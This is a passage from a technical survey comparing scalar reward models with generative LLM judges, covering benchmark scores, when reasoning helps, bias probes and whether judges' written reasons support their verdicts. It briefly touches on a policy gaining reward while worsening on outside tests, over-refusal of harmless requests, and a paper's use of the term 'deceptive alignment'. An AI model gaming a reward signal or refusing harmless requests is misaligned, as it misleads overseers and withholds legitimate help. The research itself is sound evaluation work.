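| PPE, human preference | 68.3 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 67.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 58.2 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Mean | 68.6 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Averaged over the two halves of PPE, the scalar BTRM scores 67.5, compared with 62.25 for one run of the generative judge. A vote over 32 runs raises the generative judge only to 62.85. It reaches 65.2 when another model, itself a scalar one, first discards the half of the judgements that it rates as least reliable. On RewardBench and RMB the order reverses, with the generative judge ahead by 4.3 and 11.1 points after a single run. (RMB simulates real-world use, with 25,845 items across 49 applications according to *Reason Only When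 Needed* (2026).)

The overall winner depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. A single run of the generative judge leads by 1.3 points when the four columns count equally, and by about 3.4 points when the two halves of PPE count as one benchmark. Without RMB, the scalar model leads 72.2 to 70.2.

The result on PPE's correctness half is surprising, because working through tasks with checkable answers ought to help a judge. Perhaps Gemma 2 27B doesn't solve such problems well enough to write reliable critiques, but the experiment doesn't test this.

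A test of response length also favours scalar models. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained both kinds of model on each group. The scalar models reached similar accuracy on long responses whichever group they had trained on. The generative judges did better after training on longer text, and those built on Qwen models did much better than those built on Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude that scalar models generalise better, the opposite of the conclusion in *GRAM*.

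The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of change between training and test data. In the length experiment, the training pairs came from the same pipeline as the benchmark, so the test data resembled them except in length. In *GRAM*, the test prompts and labels came from a different source than the training data.

Huang and colleagues also planted factual errors or harmful phrases in responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and tested how well one judge of each kind detected them. GPT-4o, the generative judge, became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from the Skywork series handled longer responses better but was best at detecting errors near the end. Because the test used only one model of each kind, and the two were trained very differently, it can't show that either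 pattern comes from the form of the judge's output.

### The effect of seeing both responses

The generative judges in these comparisons read both responses together, whereas an ordinary scalar model scores each one separately. In *GRAM*, the prompt for scoring a test response includes the competing response as the reference. DeepSeek's GRM gives each response its own score, but only after reading all of them.

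PairRM-27B helps to separate the effect of direct comparison from the effect of output form, because it reads both responses but writes nothing. It scored 87.1 on RewardBench, 5.4 points above BTRM and 1.1 above a single run of the generative judge. Direct comparison is therefore enough to close the gap on that benchmark. On RMB, PairRM scored 58.2, barely above BTRM and far below the generative judge's 69.0, so something else must explain the judge's lead there.

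Mahan and colleagues also trained a PairRM model, which did worse on RewardBench than their answer-only judge even though both read the two responses together. So reading the responses together doesn't fully explain the judge's performance there either. Its pretrained token vectors or written instructions may also help it on unfamiliar data.

General-purpose models score much higher when they can compare responses directly. Huang and colleagues had six of them judge long responses, either by picking the best from a list or by marking each one separately. GPT-4.1 was right 74.6% of the time when picking from a list and 53.1% when marking separately. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 73.6% and 40.8%. Much of the drop comes from ties, because the researchers counted an item as wrong if any rejected response received the same mark as the good one. Scalar models rarely produce ties, so a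 benchmark that counts ties as wrong favours them for a reason that has little to do with how well they judge quality.

A generative judge trained on pairs of responses can also fail when the task isn't a pairwise comparison. Huang and colleagues asked three fine-tuned judges to choose the best of four responses. The 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge returned no usable answer on 23.3% of items, and the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic failed on 68.8%. When asked to score each response separately, they failed on 46.7% and 73.9%, respectively. A scalar model outputs a number rather than text, so it can't make formatting errors, and it can rank four responses as easily as two.

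### Extra runs and written rationales

The generative scores from Mahan and colleagues are majority votes over 32 runs. Voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench in the UltraFeedback experiment. If that gain applies to the best reasoning judge, a single run would score about 78%, no better than the answer-only judge's 78.9%. In the UltraInteract experiment, voting added 4.9 points on RewardBench, too little to explain a lead of more than 16 points over the answer-only judge on reasoning items.

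DeepSeek's mean scores are similarly sensitive. GRM's 69.9 for one run comes from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, one run averaged 67.9, slightly below BTRM's 68.6. A scalar model returns the same score each time it processes the same text, so it can't benefit from voting over repeated runs. A comparison at equal compute would have to give the scalar model something else, such as more parameters or several separately trained copies to average.

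However, votes and rationales can't explain all of the generative models' advantage. The answer-only baseline in *GRAM* generates no reasoning and needs only two passes, one for each order of the responses, but it beats the scalar model by about 6 points on RewardBench.

Written rationales make the largest difference in step-by-step mathematics, where researchers use process reward models to judge every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The discriminative version puts a classifier on top of the language model and trains it on a label for each step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generative alternative, ThinkPRM, which writes out a check of each step before labelling that step correct or incorrect.

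"Process Reward Models That Think" compares ThinkPRM, a generative model, with a discriminative model built on the same base, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to reason at length. The discriminative model learned from all of PRM800K, a dataset with 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM learned from 1,000 written verifications that used about 8,000 of those labels, or roughly 1%. On ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution, ThinkPRM beat the discriminative model by up to 8 points of F1, a measure that combines accuracy on faulty and faultless solutions. ThinkPRM models also did better as verifiers outside mathematics, by 8 points on a subset of GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and by 4.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

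ThinkPRM trained on about one-ninetieth as many labels as the discriminative model, but it learned mostly from verifications written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with more than twice as many parameters as ThinkPRM. Khalifa and colleagues kept only verifications that matched the human label on every step and stayed under a length limit. If these texts run to at least 1,000 tokens each, as ThinkPRM's own output typically does, they gave ThinkPRM over a million tokens to imitate, while the discriminative model received 712,000 binary labels. ThinkPRM also uses far more computation on each solution, because it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check it, while the discriminative model only reads it.

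The base model's existing abilities also matter. Before fine-tuning the reasoning models, Khalifa and colleagues prompted them to verify solutions. The models often got stuck in loops, ran out of tokens or solved the problem themselves instead of judging the given solution, and changing a few words of the instruction could move the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples removed most of these failures and raised the smallest model's score by more than 70 points. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that the models could already check mathematics to some extent, and that the examples largely taught them to finish and to report a verdict in the right form. The discriminative model starts from the same weights, but its classifier cannot use the base model's ability to reason in writing before giving a verdict.

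### Base model and quantity of data

Most published comparisons between the two kinds of reward model involve models that also differ in other ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained both kinds on the same set of about 40,000 human-labelled comparisons, but from different base models. Its best scalar models started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above the best earlier results. The paper reports a further improvement from generative judges, but these started from a model that already reasoned before answering, so the improvement reflects the change of base model as well as the change of judge.

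Scalar models can also improve a lot with more data. The Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar models were trained on a very large curated set of preferences. The table gives the scores that *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists for two of them and an earlier Skywork model, with the best scalar results from *HelpSteer3-Preference* for comparison.

| Scalar model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
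| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 70B | – | 82.4 | 73.7 |

The new 8-billion-parameter Skywork model matches scalar models almost nine times its size. It scores about 10.5 points higher than the earlier Skywork model on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but only 0.6 higher on RewardBench, where there is little room to improve. Part of the gain may come from the newer Qwen3 base. Uncertainty-Router-8B, a generative judge of the same size in the same comparison, scores 91.6 on RewardBench and 81.9 on RM-Bench, slightly below the new Skywork model on both.

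When both kinds are trained on the same data, most of the gaps between them are smaller than the gains from data. Comparison with a weak scalar baseline trained on a modest public dataset can therefore make a generative judge look better than the available alternatives. In *GRAM*, the scalar baseline scores 74.1 on RewardBench, about 19 points below the earlier Skywork model, although both have 8 billion parameters and start from Llama 3.1.

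Size seems to matter more for generative judges. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues compared public and newly trained judges on seven test sets. They trained their reasoning judge, RM-NLHF, on 164,000 pairs and rewarded it for critiques that resemble human ones.

| Judge | Kind | RewardBench 2 | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General model with a prompt | 83.4 | 74.6 |
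| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Scalar | 80.0 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 79.1 | 68.7 |
| RM-NLHF-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| RRM-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 72.6 | 70.4 |
| RM-NLHF-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 57.6 | 64.8 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 46.8 | 57.6 |

At 7 or 8 billion parameters, both scalar models beat both reasoning judges, and the margins are wide on RewardBench 2. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF has a higher mean score than the 70-billion-parameter scalar model. Wang and colleagues infer that generative judges benefit more from scale.

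Before any training as judges, though, the 7B Qwen model averaged 52.1 on the seven tests with only a prompt, and the 32B model averaged 66.7, a gap of 14.6 points. RM-NLHF training narrowed the gap to 8.2, so the larger judge's advantage came from its base model. A prompted Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 57.6, well above the Qwen model of nearly the same size, so parameter count isn't the only factor. The scalar models in the table also come from different groups and datasets, so the apparent effect of size on them is hard to interpret.

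### Current standings on RewardBench 2

Scores on RewardBench 2 are comparable only within one paper. The earlier Skywork model scores 79.1 in the table above but 71.8 in the listing by Huang and colleagues. Differences in procedure can cause such gaps. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes the section on equally valid answers, which leaves 1,763 of the 1,865 items. It also sets aside another 500 for developing its method and averages over three runs.

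In the listing by Huang and colleagues, the two kinds are close at the top. Gemini 2.5 Flash leads with 77.2, followed by Claude Opus 4 and the scalar INF-ORM at 76.5 each, and another 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 76.1. GPT-4.1 scores 72.3 and GPT-4o 64.9. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 scores higher than all three scalar models, which score higher than every reasoning judge trained for judging. The best general models now compete with specialised scalar models on this benchmark, while generative judges that developers can train and run themselves still tend to score lower. These listings date from early 2026 and cover models from 2025 and before, so they don't show how the newest general models would rank.

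The top scores on Long-form RewardBench, published in March 2026, are also close. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 74.9, GPT-4.1 scores 74.6, and Claude Opus 4 and a 70-billion-parameter scalar model both score 74.4. Skywork's first place is doubtful because both Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the table score above 85% on question answering, where no other listed model exceeds 61.1%. With a more typical 60% there, the 3-billion-parameter model's total would be about 71.

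Huang and colleagues single out mathematics as the area where generative models do best, with accuracy above 90%, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash reaches that level, at 90.2%. Claude Opus 4 scores 80.1% and GPT-4.1 78.4%, while most scalar models score near 70%. The small Skywork model scores 78.7%, about the same as GPT-4.1, without writing out any reasoning.

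## Does reasoning before the verdict improve it?

Reasoning usually makes a judge's verdicts more accurate on material it can check, such as mathematics and code, sometimes by about 20 percentage points. The gains are smaller on safety, factual knowledge and matters of taste, where reasoning can even lower accuracy. The reasoning judges in the previous section often had other advantages, so a cleaner test is to have one model judge the same pairs with and without reasoning. This is easy with hybrid models such as the Qwen3 family, because users can switch the chain of thought on or off without changing the weights.

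### How reasoning could help or hurt

A chain of thought lets a judge write down intermediate results and use them later, as in the cable-package example. The judge can check a solution line by line, or solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the two responses. When there is no answer to compute, it can list what the prompt requires, such as a word limit or a tone, and test each response against the list. Without such a list, it may rely more on an overall impression, which length and polish can strongly affect.

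The same steps can also introduce errors. A judge that solves the problem incorrectly will mark down the correct response, and everything it writes afterwards builds on the mistake. A judge that lists requirements can include ones irrelevant to the prompt. When the better response is obvious, further reasoning can only change the verdict from right to wrong.

The net effect depends on how often each of these happens. Suppose a judge is right on a share $a$ of items without reasoning, and that reasoning corrects a share $f$ of its wrong verdicts and spoils a share $s$ of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

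$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)f$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)f > a\,s$. Take $f = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$. A judge that starts at 60% rises to 74%, but a judge that starts at 90% falls to 86%, although its reasoning corrects and spoils verdicts at the same rates. Reasoning therefore has to be much more reliable to help on easy items than on hard ones.

### The early evidence from mathematics

Zhang and colleagues built all three verifiers in *Generative Verifiers* (discriminative, answer-only and reasoning) from Gemma models. The paper's best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of the problems with one attempt and no verifier. The share rose to 93.4% when Gemini wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the reasoning verifier, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, picked the best one, averaging its scores over 32 justifications for each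 solution. The 20-point gain therefore combines the effects of choosing among many solutions, of reasoning and of repeated runs.

The other headline gains also compare using the reasoning verifier with using no verifier. The share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3% on two word puzzles, sorting words and joining their last letters, and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

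Measuring what reasoning contributes requires comparing the reasoning verifier with another verifier. It did substantially better than the answer-only verifier, which performed about as well as the discriminative one. For four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the paper gives the exact percentages of problems solved with the discriminative and reasoning verifiers. Both had trained only on grade-school problems.

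| Subject | One attempt, no verifier | Discriminative verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Most of the improvement in every row comes from having any verifier at all. The reasoning verifier adds 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains in the two harder subjects. Elsewhere in the paper, its advantage is also larger on harder problems. On MATH, which is much harder than the training problems, it matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, compared with only 1.2 times fewer on GSM8K.

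These gains depended on good training data. A 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 91.7% on GSM8K when Gemini was given a reference solution to help it write the training justifications, and 87.8% when it was not. Zhang and colleagues also prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, without training it as a verifier, to reason about each solution, and took a vote over 32 runs. It did worse than the much smaller Gemma verifiers, so chain-of-thought prompting alone did not make a general model of that generation a good judge of mathematics.

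### Switching reasoning on and off

By 2025 developers were training general models to reason at length, mainly on problems with checkable answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ability carries over to judging. They ran three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with and without reasoning, using the same prompt, and presented every pair of responses in both orders. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without reasoning and then with it.

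| RewardBench category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Averaged over the four categories, every model gains about 10 points, but the categories that improve most depend on model size. The smallest model gains 19 points on ordinary chat and almost nothing on Chat Hard, where one response is a tempting wrong answer. The largest model gains nearly 19 points on Chat Hard but only 1 on ordinary chat, where it had little room to improve. The smallest model stays below the 50% expected from guessing on both Chat Hard and Safety, apparently because it can't do the checking those items require, however long its reasoning is.

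In the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code, the gain is 19 to 21 points at every size. This hides a difference in how well the models reason. At 0.6 billion parameters, reasoning removes a net 39% of the errors, at 1.7 billion 62%, and at 4 billion 83%. The larger models make fewer mistakes without reasoning, but they also correct a larger share of those they make. (The paper's text names Chat Hard as the category with the largest gap throughout, which doesn't match its own figures.)

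Jayarao and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning off. Each figure is an average over the four categories, and compute is relative to the plain judge.

| 4B judge | Accuracy | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no reasoning | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Three runs combined | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| A written rubric | 84.0 | 1.3 |
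| A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Combining three quick verdicts adds less than a point, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't come from extra computation alone. Giving the judge a reference answer produces more than half the gain that reasoning does. This fits the idea that a reasoning judge works partly by solving the problem first, since the reference answer supplies a solution. However, the reference answer comes from a much stronger model, and the compute figure doesn't appear to include the compute used to write it.

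The result also holds outside English. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, reasoning raised the average from 75.6% to 84.5%.

### Where the gains come from

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using RewardBench and two harder benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. This reduced each model's errors by between a quarter and a third.

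The 4-billion-parameter model gains 4.5 points, less than half the gain that Jayarao and colleagues found for a model of the same size. One likely reason is that *Reasoning Is Not Free* prompts its "non-reasoning" judge for "a short explanation" before the verdict, which makes it a reasoning judge by the definition used here. The comparison is therefore between short and long reasoning, and the measured gain may understate the gain over a judge that writes nothing before its verdict.

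The mix of subjects in each benchmark probably matters too. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code, while scores in safety and knowledge improved only slightly and sometimes fell. Mathematics and code make up 48% of RewardBench but only 26% of JudgeBench, half of which is college-level knowledge questions. In RewardBench 2, as the study used it, mathematics makes up 10% and there is no coding section. An average gain on RewardBench can therefore overstate how much reasoning would help a judge of everyday requests.

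The two studies also report very different increases in computation. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, the 4-billion-parameter judge used about six times as many tokens with reasoning as without, whereas Jayarao and colleagues put its total computation at 1.8 times the baseline. Both figures can be right, because a judge also processes the tokens it reads. If it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 600 instead of 100, it writes six times as much but processes only about 1.5 times as many tokens in all.

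### One error caught, one right verdict lost

*Reasoning Is Not Free* includes examples in which the same model reached different verdicts in its two modes. In a mathematics item from JudgeBench, the solution depends on how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7 (7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49), and 49 contributes a second factor because it is 7 × 7. The total is

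$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{50}{7} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \tfrac{50}{49} \right\rfloor = 7 + 1 = 8$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Response A got this right, and response B undercounted the contribution of 49. Without long reasoning, the judge chose B because its explanations were more detailed. With reasoning, it worked through the formula, found B's error and chose A.

The other item is a multiple-choice medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. Response B listed options D, G and I as plausible and answered D. In its non-reasoning mode, the judge chose Response B, which matched the benchmark's label, and praised it for its detail and for committing to a single answer. In its reasoning mode, the judge concluded that the right option was I, a 128 Hz tuning fork, and counted Response B's answer of D as a mistake. It also criticised Response B for mentioning the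 dominant arm and for not explaining why 128 Hz is better than 256 Hz. It chose Response A, which did not match the label.

Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant considerations, and the complaint about 256 Hz looks like one. But the judge's own answer to the question seems to have done more damage. Once the judge had chosen answer I, a response that chose D could hardly win. Solving the problem first carries this risk, which is greatest on knowledge questions, because a model that lacks a fact usually can't work it out by writing more.

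Without reasoning, the judge chose the more detailed response in both examples. That response was wrong in one and right in the other, so the correct verdict that reasoning overturned may have been luck. A third example shows why reasoning leaves the verdict unchanged on many items. One response attributes the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide, and the judge chose correctly with and without reasoning.

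Even when a judge can find an error by calculation, it may not do so reliably. One solution in *Generative Verifiers* simplifies $-1 + \frac{3}{2}(x-8)$ to $\frac{3}{2}x - \frac{23}{2}$, when the constant should be $-13$. The justification printed in the paper identifies the faulty step and ends in "No", but the average probability of "Yes" across all the justifications was 0.438, so a large share of the runs must have accepted the mistake. Reasoning still helped, since the discriminative verifier gave the same solution 0.827.

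### Safety and taste

Safety is the weakest category for reasoning in the RewardBench results, and a written rubric worked better there. At 4 billion parameters, a rubric without reasoning raised safety accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning without a rubric raised it to only 87.7%. At 1.7 billion, accuracy was 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with reasoning. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt also beat reasoning on safety at all three model sizes.

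Whether an assistant should refuse a request depends on a policy. The rubrics spelled out what a proper refusal contains and also covered the error of refusing a harmless request. A model can reason at length about a borderline request and still apply a different policy from the one behind the labels, because reasoning doesn't give it information about that policy.

This comparison favours rubrics somewhat, since the researchers wrote a separate one for each part of the benchmark. Even so, the smallest model's safety accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.0% with rubrics. The published comparison doesn't include a judge that used both a rubric and reasoning, which might work better together than either does alone.

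There is no agreed policy for judging creative writing. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of human preferences between pieces of creative writing, reports that reasoning can lower a judge's accuracy there. This may be because a written argument gives weight to qualities that are easy to name, such as a consistent plot, while readers often respond to qualities they couldn't name. The labels on subjective items are also noisy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between annotators of 66% and 63% on two well-known sets of open-ended responses. When agreement is that low, more careful analysis can do little to improve a judge's accuracy, because no analysis can predict the random part of a label.

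### Position and other distractions

A judge's verdict should not change when something irrelevant changes. Jayarao and colleagues tested this with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 items from RewardBench. They swapped the order of the two responses, made one response longer, or inserted a sentence irrelevant to quality. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

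| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The two responses swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| A claim that ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert wrote a response | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| A statement about an assistant's gender, race or health | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| A remark about an assistant's volunteer work | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| The rejected response becomes longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

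Reasoning improved every average, with the largest gain on length bias, but some categories had exceptions. On Chat Hard, for example, claims about who wrote a response changed the verdict slightly more often with reasoning than without.

Some of this robustness probably follows from better accuracy. In the Reasoning category, consistency after a swap rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, about as much as accuracy did. On ordinary chat, where accuracy hardly changed, consistency stayed at 95.25%. A judge that can work out which answer is correct has less need for a cue such as position. Reasoning may therefore reduce the number of cases uncertain enough for bias to determine the verdict, without making the model less biased in general.

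### Taking the explanation away

Feng and colleagues normally required their judges to write a detailed explanation before the verdict. In a follow-up, they changed the prompt to require the verdict alone. This removes more text than the non-reasoning setting in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, which still allows a short explanation.

The SAGE test suite has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and are close in quality, as they would be when a judge scores samples from a single policy. SAGE has no labels. It measures how often a judge's verdict fails to reverse when two answers swap places, and how many verdicts would have to change for them all to fit a single ranking. Across thirteen models, these measures correlated strongly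 with error rates on labelled data (about 0.88 for RewardBench 2), although a judge could do well on both and still prefer the wrong answers.

Without explanations, most judges became less consistent on both versions. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while a few models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved. Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that weaker judges need the explanation and top models can do without it.

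Their own figures make that interpretation doubtful. With explanations, Qwen3-30B was inconsistent on 41% of the hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 47%, so the supposedly stronger model was the less consistent judge to begin with. Perhaps DeepSeek-V3 did no worse without explanations because they had not been helping it. The experiment shows that some judges benefit much more than others from writing an explanation, but general ability may not explain the difference.

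A judge that reasons afresh about every pair can apply different criteria each time, valuing brevity in one comparison and thoroughness in the next. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues ran another experiment in which the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for all 15 pairs. Swap inconsistency fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that didn't fit a single ranking fell by 11.0%. Some of the value of reasoning therefore comes from choosing criteria, and a judge can lose that value if it chooses new ones for each pair.

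More deliberation brought mixed results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has low, medium and high reasoning settings, became more consistent at higher settings, but the paper calls the improvement minor. A debate between several copies of one model, in roles such as critic and scientist, often made verdicts less consistent. For Qwen3-4B, inconsistency on easy pairs rose from 13% to 33%. For Qwen3-30B, it also rose on easy pairs but fell from 65% to 52% on hard ones. Debate may correct some verdicts and spoil others, which would explain the difference, since easy pairs have few errors to correct.

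### When reasoning pays

Reasoning helps most when a response contains an error that the judge can find by working through it. Such errors are common in mathematics and code, and in the tempting wrong answers in Chat Hard. The judge must also be capable enough to find them. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 19 points on mathematics and code but only 2 on Chat Hard, so the same model can be strong enough for one kind of item and too weak for another.

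If the judge applies the wrong standard, a rubric or a few examples may help more than reasoning and use less compute. If it lacks the necessary knowledge, a reference answer is a more direct remedy. If its verdicts are nearly always right without reasoning, developers can leave reasoning off and lose little accuracy.

Reasoning on every item isn't always the most accurate choice. In one experiment in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 67.3%, and a version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 79.9%. A small network that chose between the two for each item reached 80.9%, which was possible only because the ordinary model got some items right that the reasoning model got wrong. The gain is small, though, and the two models had different weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

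The Qwen3 comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters, so the effect on the largest current models is uncertain. A stronger model makes fewer errors without reasoning (a smaller $1-a$), so there is less to correct. It should also reason better, which raises $f$ and lowers $s$. From 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, these effects roughly cancelled in mathematics and code, where the gain stayed near 20 points. The gain can't stay that large as accuracy without reasoning approaches 100%, so for the strongest models any large gains would have to come from harder items than those in RewardBench.

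## Does the written justification support the verdict?

A judge's written justification often doesn't support its verdict. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that its reasons are sound. Several groups found in 2026 that a large share of correct verdicts came with justifications that missed the decisive difference between the responses. Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict reduces this problem and usually raises accuracy. There is much less evidence on whether the stated reasons produce the verdict.

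### A right verdict for a wrong reason

Suppose a user asks for the three primary colours of light. Response A is "Red, green and blue." Response B is "Red, yellow and blue." A judge writes, "Response B lists only two colours, while Response A lists all three. Better answer: A". The verdict is correct, but Response B does list three colours. Its mistake is listing yellow instead of green.

Verdict-only training checks only the final letter against the label, so this judgement gets a reward of 1. Suppose GRPO samples four judgements: two that point out the yellow, this one, and one that picks B. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the three judgements with the correct verdict get the same advantage, +0.58, regardless of the reasons they give.

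A justification can also be accurate but have no influence on the verdict. A judge with a strong position bias might write a correct sentence about yellow but choose A only because it comes first. Conversely, the judge in the example may have miscounted the colours and chosen A for that reason, so that a false reason caused a correct verdict. Testing whether the reasons are correct therefore requires a different experiment from testing whether they caused the verdict.

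Researchers check whether the reasons are correct by comparing them with the responses, or with the reasons people gave for the same choice. To find out whether the reasons caused the verdict, they have to change something and see whether the verdict changes. In the most direct experiment, they edit the justification and leave the responses alone. In the example, a researcher would change the claim that B lists two colours to say that it lists three, then let the judge continue to its verdict. The claim affected the verdict if the probability of "A" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but if it stays at 0.95, the verdict depends on something else. In a less direct experiment, researchers change an irrelevant part of the prompt, such as a label naming each response's author. If the verdict changes with the label while the justification discusses accuracy, the justification has left out the cause.

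### How common wrong reasons are

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare judges' critiques with the human critiques in the HelpSteer3 data. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning judge RM-R1. In one of the paper's examples, a judge picks the better of two accounts of the French Revolution but calls both factually correct and bases its choice on structure. The human reviewer wrote that the rejected account contains historical errors.

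*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures what it calls spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose justification misses the decisive reason. The table gives some of its results on HelpSteer3, in per cent.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 75.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 77.5 | 29.5 |
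| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | 79.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 |

The accuracies are within 6 points of each other, but spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59%. Gemini 3 Pro's low figure is doubtful because the same model compiled the reference reasons and decided whether each justification matched them. For two other benchmarks, which had labels but no human reasons, Gemini was told which response was better and then wrote the reference reasons, so these are also explanations of a verdict that was already fixed.

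The difference between the first two rows may matter in training. Lai and colleagues trained a policy from Qwen3-8B with each judge. Both policies earned steadily more reward, but only the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests. The one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The comparison covers only two judges, and they differ in more than their justifications, so it can't show that the wrong reasons caused the decline.

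*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement with human reasons more finely. The researchers had GPT-5 break the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds the character limit", and kept only items with three to seven points. The judge lists its five most important reasons, and another language model matches them one-to-one with the human points, so that a single vague reason can't count several times. Rationale consistency is the share of the human points that the judge recovers.

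One item asks for short advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human annotators preferred Response B, partly because Response A never mentions the app's name and exceeds the limit. The justification from OpenAI's o3 included three of the annotators' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but its justification included none of them. It listed the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and didn't check the length of either response.

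Across 19 models, the best scores were only about 0.4. A true reason that the annotators didn't mention adds nothing to the score, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the models' reasons were false. The paper calls the mismatch "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims during training. Its measurements show that the models' reasons agree poorly with human reasons, but they don't show that the models are concealing anything.

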